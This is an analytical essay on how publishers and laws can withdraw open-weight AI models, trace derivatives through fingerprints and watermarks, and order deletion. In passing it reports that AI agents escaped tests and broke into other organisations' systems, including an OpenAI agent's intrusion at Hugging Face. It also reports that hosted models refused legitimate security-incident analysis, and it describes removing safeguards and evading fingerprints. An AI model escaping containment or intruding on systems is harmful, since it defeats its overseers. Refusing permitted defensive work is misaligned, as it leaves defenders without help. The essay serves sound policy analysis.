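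Casper and colleagues think that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult. But most people don't have to overcome that difficulty themselves, because one person can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone else, just as one downloader was enough to keep WizardLM-2 available. Removal therefore has to be too difficult for the most capable person willing to share an altered copy.

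Some researchers are trying to confine selected dangerous abilities to a separate part of the model, which the developer could leave out of the public release. This looks more promising than hiding knowledge in the weights, because users would never receive the dangerous part, but researchers have so far demonstrated it only in small models. Encrypting the weights so that they run only on authorised hardware is also unproven for the largest models, and it would remove some of the freedom that makes open weights useful.

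### Hugging Face's own use of GLM-5.2

Hugging Face had a practical reason to value capable open-weight models. When an OpenAI agent broke into its systems in July 2026, hosted models refused to help analyse the attack, so the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

The refusals are understandable because an investigator has to show the model hostile commands and malicious code, which can look much like preparation for an attack. An investigator using an open-weight model doesn't depend on another company's filter and can run the model locally, which keeps stolen passwords and other sensitive records in-house. Z.ai made a related argument when it launched GLM-5.3, saying that small security teams and open-source developers should not need the approval of a few closed-model companies to get good defensive tools.

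Those companies could instead approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. This would help large organisations that plan ahead much more than a small company that discovers a break-in on a Saturday night and has never applied.

Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for keeping a capable open-weight model available to defenders, but weaker evidence for releasing GLM-5.3. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the older model's cyber capabilities at about the level of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February. According to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploit-writing benchmarks, but Hugging Face had managed its investigation without that improvement.

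## Tracing derivatives and warning their users

If Z.ai found a serious fault in GLM-5.2, it could tell Hugging Face's security staff. But it doesn't know who most of the model's other users are, and many of them use a derivative that someone else made. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* points out that developers of open-weight models often have no practical way to monitor or correct what others do with them. To warn people, a publisher has to find out which models and applications were built from its own, and then contact their users.

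### Following the records on Hugging Face

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how well restrictions on harmful use reach a model's derivatives. Some publishers write these restrictions into their licences and expect others to pass them on. A warning on a model's page would have to spread in much the same way, because fine-tuning or compressing a model doesn't copy the page.

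The researchers collected details of 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025. To reconstruct the family trees, they looked for each model's parent in the fields and tags that uploaders fill in. They also searched descriptions for links and phrases such as "fine-tuned from", and repository names for endings that indicate a compressed copy. This produced 1,033,781 links between a model and its parent.

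On a sample of 417 repositories, about 94% of the links agreed with those GPT-5 found from the same pages. But the program assigned a parent to roughly three in ten of the repositories for which GPT-5 found none, so some of the family trees are probably wrong.

A second program looked for restrictions by searching the licences for prohibitions near words such as "surveillance" or "malware", and for references to acceptable use policies. If a repository only named a standard licence, the program used that licence's usual text. In a test on 200 licences, it identified 81 of the 89 that restricted harmful use and wrongly flagged three of the other 111.

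Xu and colleagues then followed the descendants of models that had such a restriction. The share that still showed one halved every 1.31 steps of derivation, such as fine-tuning or merging. If the fitted curve starts at 100%, the share left after d steps is 0.5^(d/1.31), or about 59% after one step, 35% after two, 20% after three and 2.5% after seven. These percentages are approximate because the researchers don't give the curve's starting value. The real share starts at 100%, since they chose only source models with a restriction.

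They also asked whether someone could tell from public information which restrictions applied to a model. They counted the restrictions as unclear if licence information was missing for the model or any of its ancestors, or if the model came from a merge of models with conflicting terms that nobody had resolved. The restrictions were clear for only 38% of direct derivatives. That share was sometimes above half between the second and fourth generations, then fell to 26% in the sixth and 9% in the seventh.

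Xu and colleagues call the seventh generation the "governance horizon", because beyond it at least 80% of models lack sufficient evidence. The term makes the problem sound more distant than it is, since most direct derivatives already lacked sufficient evidence. With a threshold of 60% instead of 80%, the horizon would have been the first generation.

### Three simulated remedies

The researchers simulated three rules that a hub could apply to models with missing licence information. Under the first, a model inherits the strictest terms among its ancestors, and under the second, it inherits only the terms they all share. The third, mandatory declaration, also covers models with nothing to inherit, which count as restricted by default. The table gives the average horizon, in generations, over 500 simulations.

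| Share of affected models the rule reaches | Inherit the strictest terms | Inherit only agreed terms | Mandatory declaration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Inheritance helps little at moderate rates because many models belong to families in which nobody upstream stated any terms. Mandatory declaration does better, partly because the simulation counts a model with the default label as settled even if its original publisher never intended a restriction.

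A hub could send warnings without any of these rules. It could follow the parent links in its own records, put the warning on each derivative's page and notify the account that uploaded it, so nobody would have to copy anything. Xu and colleagues recommend a similar system for restrictions, in which the hub keeps a register of derivatives. Warnings sent this way would still miss models with no documented parent, which make up more than half of the models on Hugging Face.

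Software can fill some of the gaps. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models and found that more than half of the entries for licence and method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers to guess the missing entries from each model's tags and settings file, which raised the number of traceable chains of methods from 31,795 to 131,788. These guesses don't reveal an unknown parent, but the settings file sometimes contains the parent's name. The file for the chatbot rockchatbot, for example, still contains the name of Microsoft's DialoGPT-small.

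### From models to applications

Many people use a model only through an application and never see its page on a hub. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application on GitHub, and compared the licence labels at each step. Machine-learning licences, such as the Llama licence, often forbid particular uses. When a model had such a licence and the application's label was known, the application kept the licence only 4.2% of the time and had a permissive label 78% of the time. Of 321 labelled applications that used StarCoder, a model for writing code, 314 had dropped its restrictions from the label.

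A dropped label isn't necessarily a breach, because a programmer whose application downloads the model separately can reasonably choose another licence for their own code. But people who read only the application's page won't learn about the model's restrictions or, probably, about its withdrawal. Jewitt and colleagues could include only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, so the figure for other models could be better or worse.

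Developers often fail to pass on notices even when a licence requires it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* looked at datasets and models that came with a complete licence and copyright notice. Only 27.59% of the models trained on such datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75% of the applications using such models kept the model's notice.

Jewitt and colleagues knew of no tool that follows these chains from Hugging Face to GitHub and warns people about a conflict, but their own method would help. They searched public code on GitHub for each model's name and checked that the program really loaded the model. The publisher of a withdrawn model could run the same search and post a message in each project it found. One small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turned up in 1,656 applications, few enough to message automatically. The search would miss companies that keep their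 code private.

### Comparing weights

Records don't help when an uploader omits the parent model or lies about it. A fingerprint is a feature of a model's weights or behaviour that shows which model it descends from, whatever the uploader wrote.

The most direct way to trace a derivative is to compare its weights with those of its suspected parent. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative stays much closer to its parent than to a model trained from scratch. *modelDNA* presents a free tool that reads a sample of weights from the same positions in both models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of data, instead of the whole model's 15 gigabytes. The tool then scores the samples' similarity, where 1 is a perfect match and unrelated models score about 0. A compressed copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against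 the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

The tool combines this score with three other measures to estimate the probability that one model descends from another. In a test on 13 derivatives with well-documented parents, it picked the right parent every time. None of 107 comparisons with a wrong parent reached the 90% threshold for reporting a match. The tool can also estimate the proportions of the models in a merge. For one model whose creator had mixed three others in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, though it had to be given the list of candidate models.

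These are good results from a small test. If the true rate of false matches were 1%, 107 independent comparisons would still have a 34% chance of producing none. At that rate, a search of three million models for derivatives of one withdrawn model would wrongly flag about 30,000. The developers set a high threshold because they consider a false accusation the worst mistake the tool can make. A publisher that only wants to send warnings could use a lower threshold, since people can ignore an unnecessary email.

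Disputes show why accusations of copying need more care. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. A year earlier, by contrast, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders showed that they had largely copied another model.

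### What defeats a fingerprint

Comparing weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an old one's outputs, because the new model doesn't copy the old one's weights. Adding layers can also hide the connection. *modelDNA* reports no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded an existing model from 32 layers to 48. *FNF* (2026) calls this kind of change "weight repackaging" and argues that most earlier methods overlook it. Someone who deliberately rearranges the weights can defeat three of the *modelDNA* tool's four measures.

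*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests that still work after some of these changes. The basic test gives a p-value, the probability of finding at least this much similarity if the two models had started from separate random weights. A second test compares the models' internal activity, so it also works when their structures differ, and even after someone has retrained individual layers from scratch. The researchers used it to identify which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta kept when it cut the model down to make Llama 3.2-3B.

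Other methods also run the suspect model and examine what happens inside it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AttnDiff*, needed at most 60 sets of test prompts and found similarities above 0.98 between related models, including after fine-tuning, compression and merging. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the internal activity linked to refusing a request. It identified the parents of 76 derivatives with high accuracy, but it is vulnerable to attacks that break a model's safety training, so it would be least dependable for models like the uncensored copies of GLM-5.3. A weight-based method is a better choice for those, such as *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), which doesn't require running the model.

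If a suspected derivative is a hosted model, the publisher may only be able to send it prompts and read the answers. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the original model's training data to test for descent. A model tends to retain text from late in training slightly better than text from early on, and its derivatives inherit this pattern. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned models and found strong evidence of descent in all but six. But the test is costly, and the publisher must have recorded the order of the training data.

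*Stemma* (2026) presents another test for hosted models, which assumes that the host isn't trying to evade it. This is a serious limitation, because Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, showed that a hostile host could bypass ten recently published fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful.

### Marks that the publisher adds

A publisher can also train a fingerprint into the weights before release. One common kind makes the model give an unusual answer to a secret prompt. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its fingerprints survived compression and, in most of the models tested, ordinary fine-tuning.

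Another kind is a text watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words that a test can detect in the model's writing. Merging the model with another one greatly weakens such watermarks. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first watermark designed to survive merging. The method trains the model against simulated merges.

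*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that watermarking requires the publisher to intervene in training, whereas other methods measure features that the model already has. After an incident, a publisher that didn't watermark its model can't add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded, but it can still measure these features in its original weights and compare them with those of a suspected derivative.

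### Proving descent is easier than finding copies

All these methods require a suspected derivative to test. They can show that it probably descends from a withdrawn model, but they can't find copies that nobody has made available.

A publisher can search a public hub for derivatives, but checking three million models with the *modelDNA* tool at two minutes each would take one computer more than 11 years, or 100 computers about six weeks. It makes sense to start with popular models of the right shape. The publisher can also test hosted services one at a time, but it can't test a model on a private laptop or a company's internal server without the owner's cooperation. A text watermark might show that someone used the model to write a particular article, but not who.

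A watermark like the one in the leaked Miqu model can identify a leaker only if each recipient gets a differently marked copy, but everyone who downloads public weights gets the same files. A hub could mark each download separately, though the copies would then have different hashes, and users would lose an easy way to check that a mirror is genuine.

### What a useful notice contains

Luccioni and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, proposed a standard report for publishers to issue when they withdraw a dataset. It has six parts:

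- the reasons for the withdrawal, including the risks
- how the publisher will carry it out and limit the disruption
- how people can object
- the timeline
- what will happen to the dataset afterwards, such as who may still use it
- how conferences and journals will check that new papers don't rely on it

They illustrate this with a notice that the publisher of a dataset called FaceFeels emails to everyone it has recorded as downloading the data. They also want a permanent identifier for each dataset and a central place to look up withdrawals, but accept that private copies remain out of reach.

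A notice also needs to identify the affected versions, ideally by listing the files' hashes, so that people can check what they have. *Deprecating Benchmarks* recommends putting a version number next to the benchmark's name wherever it appears. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* suggests assigning a new number whenever a data file changes, naming a contact, and keeping the withdrawal report on a permanent page after the data are gone. The notice should also give specific instructions, such as "Delete this file and any backups", which is more useful than "use with caution".

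The six parts of the notice don't include a replacement, though most users may want to know about one. Re-LAION-5B gave holders of LAION-5B something to compare their old copies with. If no safe replacement exists, the publisher should say so in the notice, or people will look for a mirror of the original.

Software registries already carry simple notices. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, a publisher can mark a version as deprecated, and anyone who installs it sees the publisher's message. On PyPI, the equivalent for Python, a publisher can "yank" a faulty release, and the installer then skips it unless the user asks for that exact version.

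Hugging Face lets a publisher link an old model's page to a newer version. The publisher has to write the reason, date and instructions into the description by hand, and a program that downloads the files won't read the description. Ajibode and colleagues note that model hubs lack the package managers that track versions of ordinary software.

Software users are also easier to warn, because a program usually fetches the packages it depends on from a registry, which can warn whoever installs them. A fine-tuned model contains an altered copy of its parent, so it never has to fetch the original. Xu and colleagues found that restrictive licence terms on PyPI weakened over the first few steps but then levelled off instead of disappearing. The comparison is rough, because they measured how strict the licences were, not whether the evidence was sufficient.

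### Why updating stays voluntary

A corrected version helps only the people who install it, and neither Apache 2.0 nor the MIT licence requires anyone to. The licence for Stable Diffusion 1.5 told users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but Runway had no way to check whether they did. *Economies of Open Intelligence* ranks models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. A re-uploaded Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second with 2.4%, behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model, with 2.8%.

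Software sometimes downloads old models without anyone deciding to. *Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes the disproportionate number of downloads of models from before 2023 to outdated automatic software. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads an old Meta model called OPT-125M as part of its routine tests.

A publisher could reach many such programs by replacing the faulty files at the same address. But programs that request an exact version to guard against hijacked accounts would not receive the replacements.

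People can also have good reasons to delay updating. A new version may answer differently, so a company has to test its product again, and a researcher may need the old version to reproduce a result. Someone who fine-tuned the faulty model has to repeat the training on the corrected one, and anyone who built on that derivative must do the same. If 80% of developers did this at each step, the repair would reach only 51% of models three steps down (0.8³). The 80% figure is invented and probably too high for hobby projects.

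Hugging Face could alert more users by having its download software print a withdrawal notice whenever a program requests an affected model. For severe faults, the software could stop until the user confirms that they want the old version. This would also alert people who maintain automated programs, since they would notice a sudden error much sooner than a warning on a web page. Neither measure would reach anyone working offline from a stored copy.

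## What legal orders and offences can reach

A publisher can warn people about a faulty model, but only the law can require them to act. Most legal orders bind only the person or company they name, such as a publisher, a host or a business using the model. A possession offence, by contrast, applies to anyone who holds the file.

| Who is bound | Law | Status | What it can do about copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
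| Publisher | US export controls | Used against two hosted models in June 2026 | Little once the weights are public |
| Publisher | EU AI Act, Article 93 | Usable since 2 August 2026 | The provider may have to attempt a recall |
| Host | EU Digital Services Act | Fully in force since 17 February 2024 | Removal from that host, if the file is illegal |
| Host | US Take It Down Act | Removal duty in force since 19 May 2026 | Removal of images, not models |
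| Company using a copy | US Federal Trade Commission orders | Used since 2019 | Deletion by the company named |
| Private holder | UK offence on AI tools for making CSAM | A bill before Parliament at the end of 2025 | Covers any copy in the country, if police find it |

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours.

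Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) says the department acted after an Amazon researcher reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as comparable to a working cyberweapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them too. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

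On 26 June the department let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It relaxed the remaining controls four days later, and Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The order was completely effective while it lasted because users had no copies of the weights.

Its legal basis was much weaker. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that such letters usually concern particular customers, often Chinese buyers of computer chips, and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

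The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and another to prevent military-intelligence use in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

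The department could argue that access amounts to an export because a foreign company can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the export rules don't treat giving a program's object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though someone can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June.

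### Why published weights are harder to control

Export law fits model weights better than it fits access to a hosted model. Rozenshtein calls weights "the actual technology item itself", and sending someone the file is much more like an ordinary export than answering their prompt is.

But eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts most unclassified technology and software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on a public website is enough to qualify. The department therefore has its strongest claim while a US company holds the weights privately, and loses most of it when the company uploads them under a licence such as Apache 2.0.

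Meta's gated release of LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023 probably wouldn't have counted as publication under the rule, because the licence limited who could have the weights. The rule doesn't specify whether a leak counts as publication.

The department could narrow the exemption for published software. It already controls files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun, even if someone has posted them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights might let it order a US hub to block foreign downloads. The order would not remove copies already downloaded abroad, and the publisher could challenge it in court on free speech grounds. Harvard Law Review traces the exemption to the constitutional protection of free speech.

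The US government has so far chosen not to control published weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted open-weight models. According to Reddie, the rule exempted them because weights cannot be contained once they are published. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and has not enforced it. Its voluntary framework for AI developers also leaves out open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

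This leaves the government with strong powers over the models that are easiest to monitor and very weak powers over the rest. The Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department in a letter on 18 June whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability as the models the department had just restricted. If they did, the order would have inconvenienced Anthropic's customers while leaving attackers with an alternative.

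### What the EU could mean by "recall"

The EU's AI Act covers open-weight models more directly. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission's AI Office can negotiate with the provider first, and if the provider promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that promise binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

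The EU AI Act doesn't define the recall of a model. The definition the European Commission reproduces is for AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots, but the Commission could apply it to downloaded weights by analogy. Under that definition, a provider would only have to try to recall the weights.

A provider could publish a withdrawal notice, ask hubs to disable copies and contact every company it knows to be using the model. If the licence allows, it could also demand deletion. It could not guarantee that others would comply. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this. The Commission would probably do better to order specific steps like these, which it can check, than to order a "recall" and argue later about what the word meant.

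Article 93 also applies only to providers, meaning those who develop a model, or have it developed, and place it on the market under their own name. The user who re-uploaded WizardLM-2 did not develop it and so does not seem to qualify as one.

People who remove a model's safeguards may also escape the EU's rules for model providers. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the European Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a provider only if the modification is significant, and removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it may not count. The Commission could therefore ask Z.ai to recall GLM-5.3, but probably could not use Article 93 against the person offering a more dangerous version of it. Z.ai is based in China and offers the model for free, but the Commission applies the rules to any provider that places a model on the EU market,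 whether or not it charges. Collecting a fine from a company with no European business could still be difficult.

The Act's exemptions for open-source models are fairly narrow. A provider qualifies if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights along with information about the model's structure and use. It then doesn't have to prepare certain technical documents or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

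These exemptions do not apply if the model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 93 contains no exception for open-source models. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet their obligations, so the Commission would have a weaker case for acting against those models before then.

The Commission has not yet recalled anything. By 6 December 2026 it had only sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal investigations could follow in December or January, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing, since it exempts research. Neither case would settle what a provider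 must do about weights that other people have downloaded.

### When a host has to remove a file

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to any site that stores users' files and serves people in the EU. A host is not liable for illegal files it doesn't know about, but it can lose that protection if it learns of one and fails to act promptly. It must let anyone report illegal content electronically, decide on each report and tell the uploader why it removed a file. Unlike a copyright notice, the report doesn't have to come from the owner of the material. Authorities can also send removal orders, but they can't require a host to monitor everything its users upload.

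The Act can cover a model as well as an image made with it. It defines illegal content as any information that breaks EU law or the law of a member country, in itself or through a related activity. A file of weights is information, but it counts as illegal content only if another law makes the file or its distribution illegal.

A dataset containing child abuse images is clearly illegal. An adapter for making nude pictures of a particular woman may be illegal in some countries but not others, and data protection law might help her if the file counts as her personal data. An uncensored language model is probably legal in most places, so Hugging Face could leave it up without breaking the Act.

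A host that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission imposed its first fine, €120 million, on the social network X in December 2025 for misleading verification badges and poor transparency. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into sexual images made with X's chatbot Grok. Both cases concerned a service that X ran, rather than model files that users could download.

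The US Take It Down Act imposes a more precise duty but covers less. It became law on 19 May 2025 and made it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Platforms had one year to set up a removal procedure. When the person in an image sends a valid request, the platform must remove the image within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty.

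The removal duty covers images and videos, not models. If a Hugging Face page offers an adapter for making nude images of a particular woman and shows a sample, she can require the company to remove the sample, assuming the Act covers the site. The adapter can stay, and other people can use it to make more images, which she would then have to find and report one by one.

Civil liberties groups object that the 48-hour limit encourages platforms to delete lawful material without checking. The Act also has no counter-notice procedure like the one Shawn Presser used after Meta's complaint. Supporters can reply that an intimate image spreads within hours, and that wrongly removing a lawful picture for a few days usually does less damage than leaving an unlawful one online. This is a good argument for images, but it would be weaker for models, because removing a popular model by mistake could break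 thousands of programs, and a delay of several days matters less when the model has already been available for months.

### Orders to delete a model

The FTC can also require a company to delete models built with wrongly obtained data. It did this in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data from Facebook users, and has since imposed similar requirements in cases involving facial recognition and children's data.

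In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The agency alleged that Everalbum had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The following year, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled a case over Kurbo, a weight-loss app that had collected data from children without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from that data.

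These orders go further than the withdrawals of the face datasets, which did not affect trained models. A similar order would have required Microsoft to delete its own models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, but it would not have affected the 20 GitHub repositories still offering such models.

The Rite Aid case shows how the FTC deals with copies held by others. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition in its shops to look for suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted customers whom the system wrongly identified. In December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images collected and any models developed from them, and tell third parties to do the same.

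Rite Aid could give those instructions because it had business relationships with the recipients. But the order bound Rite Aid, so a supplier that refused would not have broken it, and the FTC might have had to bring a separate case. The approach is still useful for a company that has licensed weights to 20 customers, but the publisher of a model with a million anonymous downloads could contact almost none of the people who have it.

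Deletion is also hard to verify. A company can delete a model from its main servers but forget a backup, or keep a derivative that nobody mentioned to the regulator. The FTC can demand compliance reports and seek penalties for violations, which gives an established business a strong reason to obey. The threat of penalties is a much weaker deterrent for a small company that has shut down or whose former staff took copies with them.

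### Why a possession offence applies to private copies

A takedown request has to be directed at a host and an FTC order at a company, but a possession offence applies directly to whoever holds the file. The holder breaks the law by keeping it, even if the publisher has disappeared and no court knows that copy exists.

Possession offences already apply to datasets that contain child abuse images. Possessing an indecent photograph of a child has been an offence in the UK since 1988. Someone charged with it can argue that they had a legitimate reason, that they had not seen the image and had no cause to suspect what it was, or that they received it without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.

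A researcher who downloaded NudeNet in 2020 could probably have relied on the second defence for years. That defence becomes harder to use after a public announcement that the dataset contains abuse images, at least if the researcher heard about it. A withdrawal notice may therefore end the ignorance that protected people who hold the dataset.

US federal law limits one defence to people who had fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. NudeNet contains far more than that. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a researcher possessed the images knowingly, but someone who finds them has good reason to call a lawyer before doing anything else.

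These offences don't clearly cover a model trained to make abuse images, because weights are not photographs. The UK government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill in February 2025, partly to close this gap, and the bill was before the House of Lords at the end of that year. It would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer an AI tool made or adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition includes electronic files, so it could cover an adapter as well as a complete program. The offence would not apply to possession that ended before it took effect.

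The bill's defences seem meant mainly for people who prevent or investigate crime. In November 2025 the government also proposed letting approved AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce abuse images, which would otherwise be hard to do without risking committing a crime.

### What limits a possession offence

Police can't see what is on a private computer, so they will mostly find these models when they search a suspect's devices for another reason, such as sharing abuse images. If we guess that they have a 2% chance each year of finding any given copy, they would find only about 10% of copies in five years (1 − 0.98⁵). The offence could have a larger effect by making people delete their copies for fear of a search, but nobody can count how many would.

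Borders also limit what a British offence can reach. It doesn't require a site in another country to stop offering the file, and a person there can keep it if local law permits. British police can still charge someone who downloads it in the UK. That is more than the Commerce Department could do about published weights, but police have to find holders one at a time.

The main limit on the law's reach is that most models have more than one use. An adapter trained on abuse images easily fits the UK definition. Stable Diffusion 1.5 doesn't, because its developers did not make it to generate such images, even though offenders used it as a base. A derivative trained on adult pornography is a less clear case. Prosecutors would need evidence of what somebody made or adapted it for, such as its name, training images or instructions. A much broader definition could hardly avoid criminalising millions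 of people who have ordinary image generators.

### Free expression, research and wider bans

The free-expression objection is strongest in the United States. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban that covered computer-generated sexual images of children even when they involved no real child and were not legally obscene. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a possession charge against Steven Anderegg, whom prosecutors accused of making obscene images of children with Stable Diffusion. The judge relied on a 1969 ruling that protects the possession of obscene material at home. Prosecutors appealed the dismissal, and more serious charges, including producing the images, went ahead.

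If US law protects some AI-generated images in a person's home, a ban on possessing the model that made them would face a serious challenge. Defenders of the ban could reply that weights are a tool, since nobody reads them to learn their author's opinions, and that a model trained on real abuse images exploits the children in them. This reply is convincing for a narrow offence like the UK's, but it would not justify banning a general language model that people use to write novels and software.

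MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, calls for a ban on dangerous models that fail a government safety assessment but opposes a ban on open models in general. MacCarthy answers the objection that criminals would download the weights abroad by comparing the ban to those on guns and child abuse images, which governments impose even though some people break them. US law can reach hubs and cloud companies, so a ban would drive the models underground, where ordinary companies and users would not want to look for them. MacCarthy accepts that copies outside US jurisdiction are the real difficulty and proposes cooperation with China.

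MacCarthy is probably right about hubs and cloud companies. The comparison with abuse images is less convincing for private holders, because those images have almost no lawful use, whereas most people with a banned programming model would have been using it for ordinary work. A government could prohibit distribution and commercial hosting without criminalising possession, but it would then give up its only legal power over the copies that hosts can't remove.

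Gomes argues that government restrictions with no supervised alternative will push users somewhere less visible, which is also the usual objection to stricter hubs. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. That proves people will evade controls when enough money is at stake, but not that the controls made anyone less safe. Weights are also much easier to smuggle than chips. Gomes has a stronger point about countries that can't afford to train their own models, since a ban would remove one of their few ways to run capable AI on their own computers.

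A possession offence would also hinder researchers. Thiel's investigation of LAION-5B required access to a dataset containing suspect links, and people who study altered models have to obtain them. The approved testing that the UK proposes would protect large laboratories and established charities, but it would be less useful to someone like Alex Champandard, who raised the LAION-5B problem with Stanford from outside any such organisation. To accommodate outsiders, the offence could include a defence for people who promptly report what they find and follow instructions about deleting it. That defence would also give holders of a bad dataset one less reason to keep quiet.
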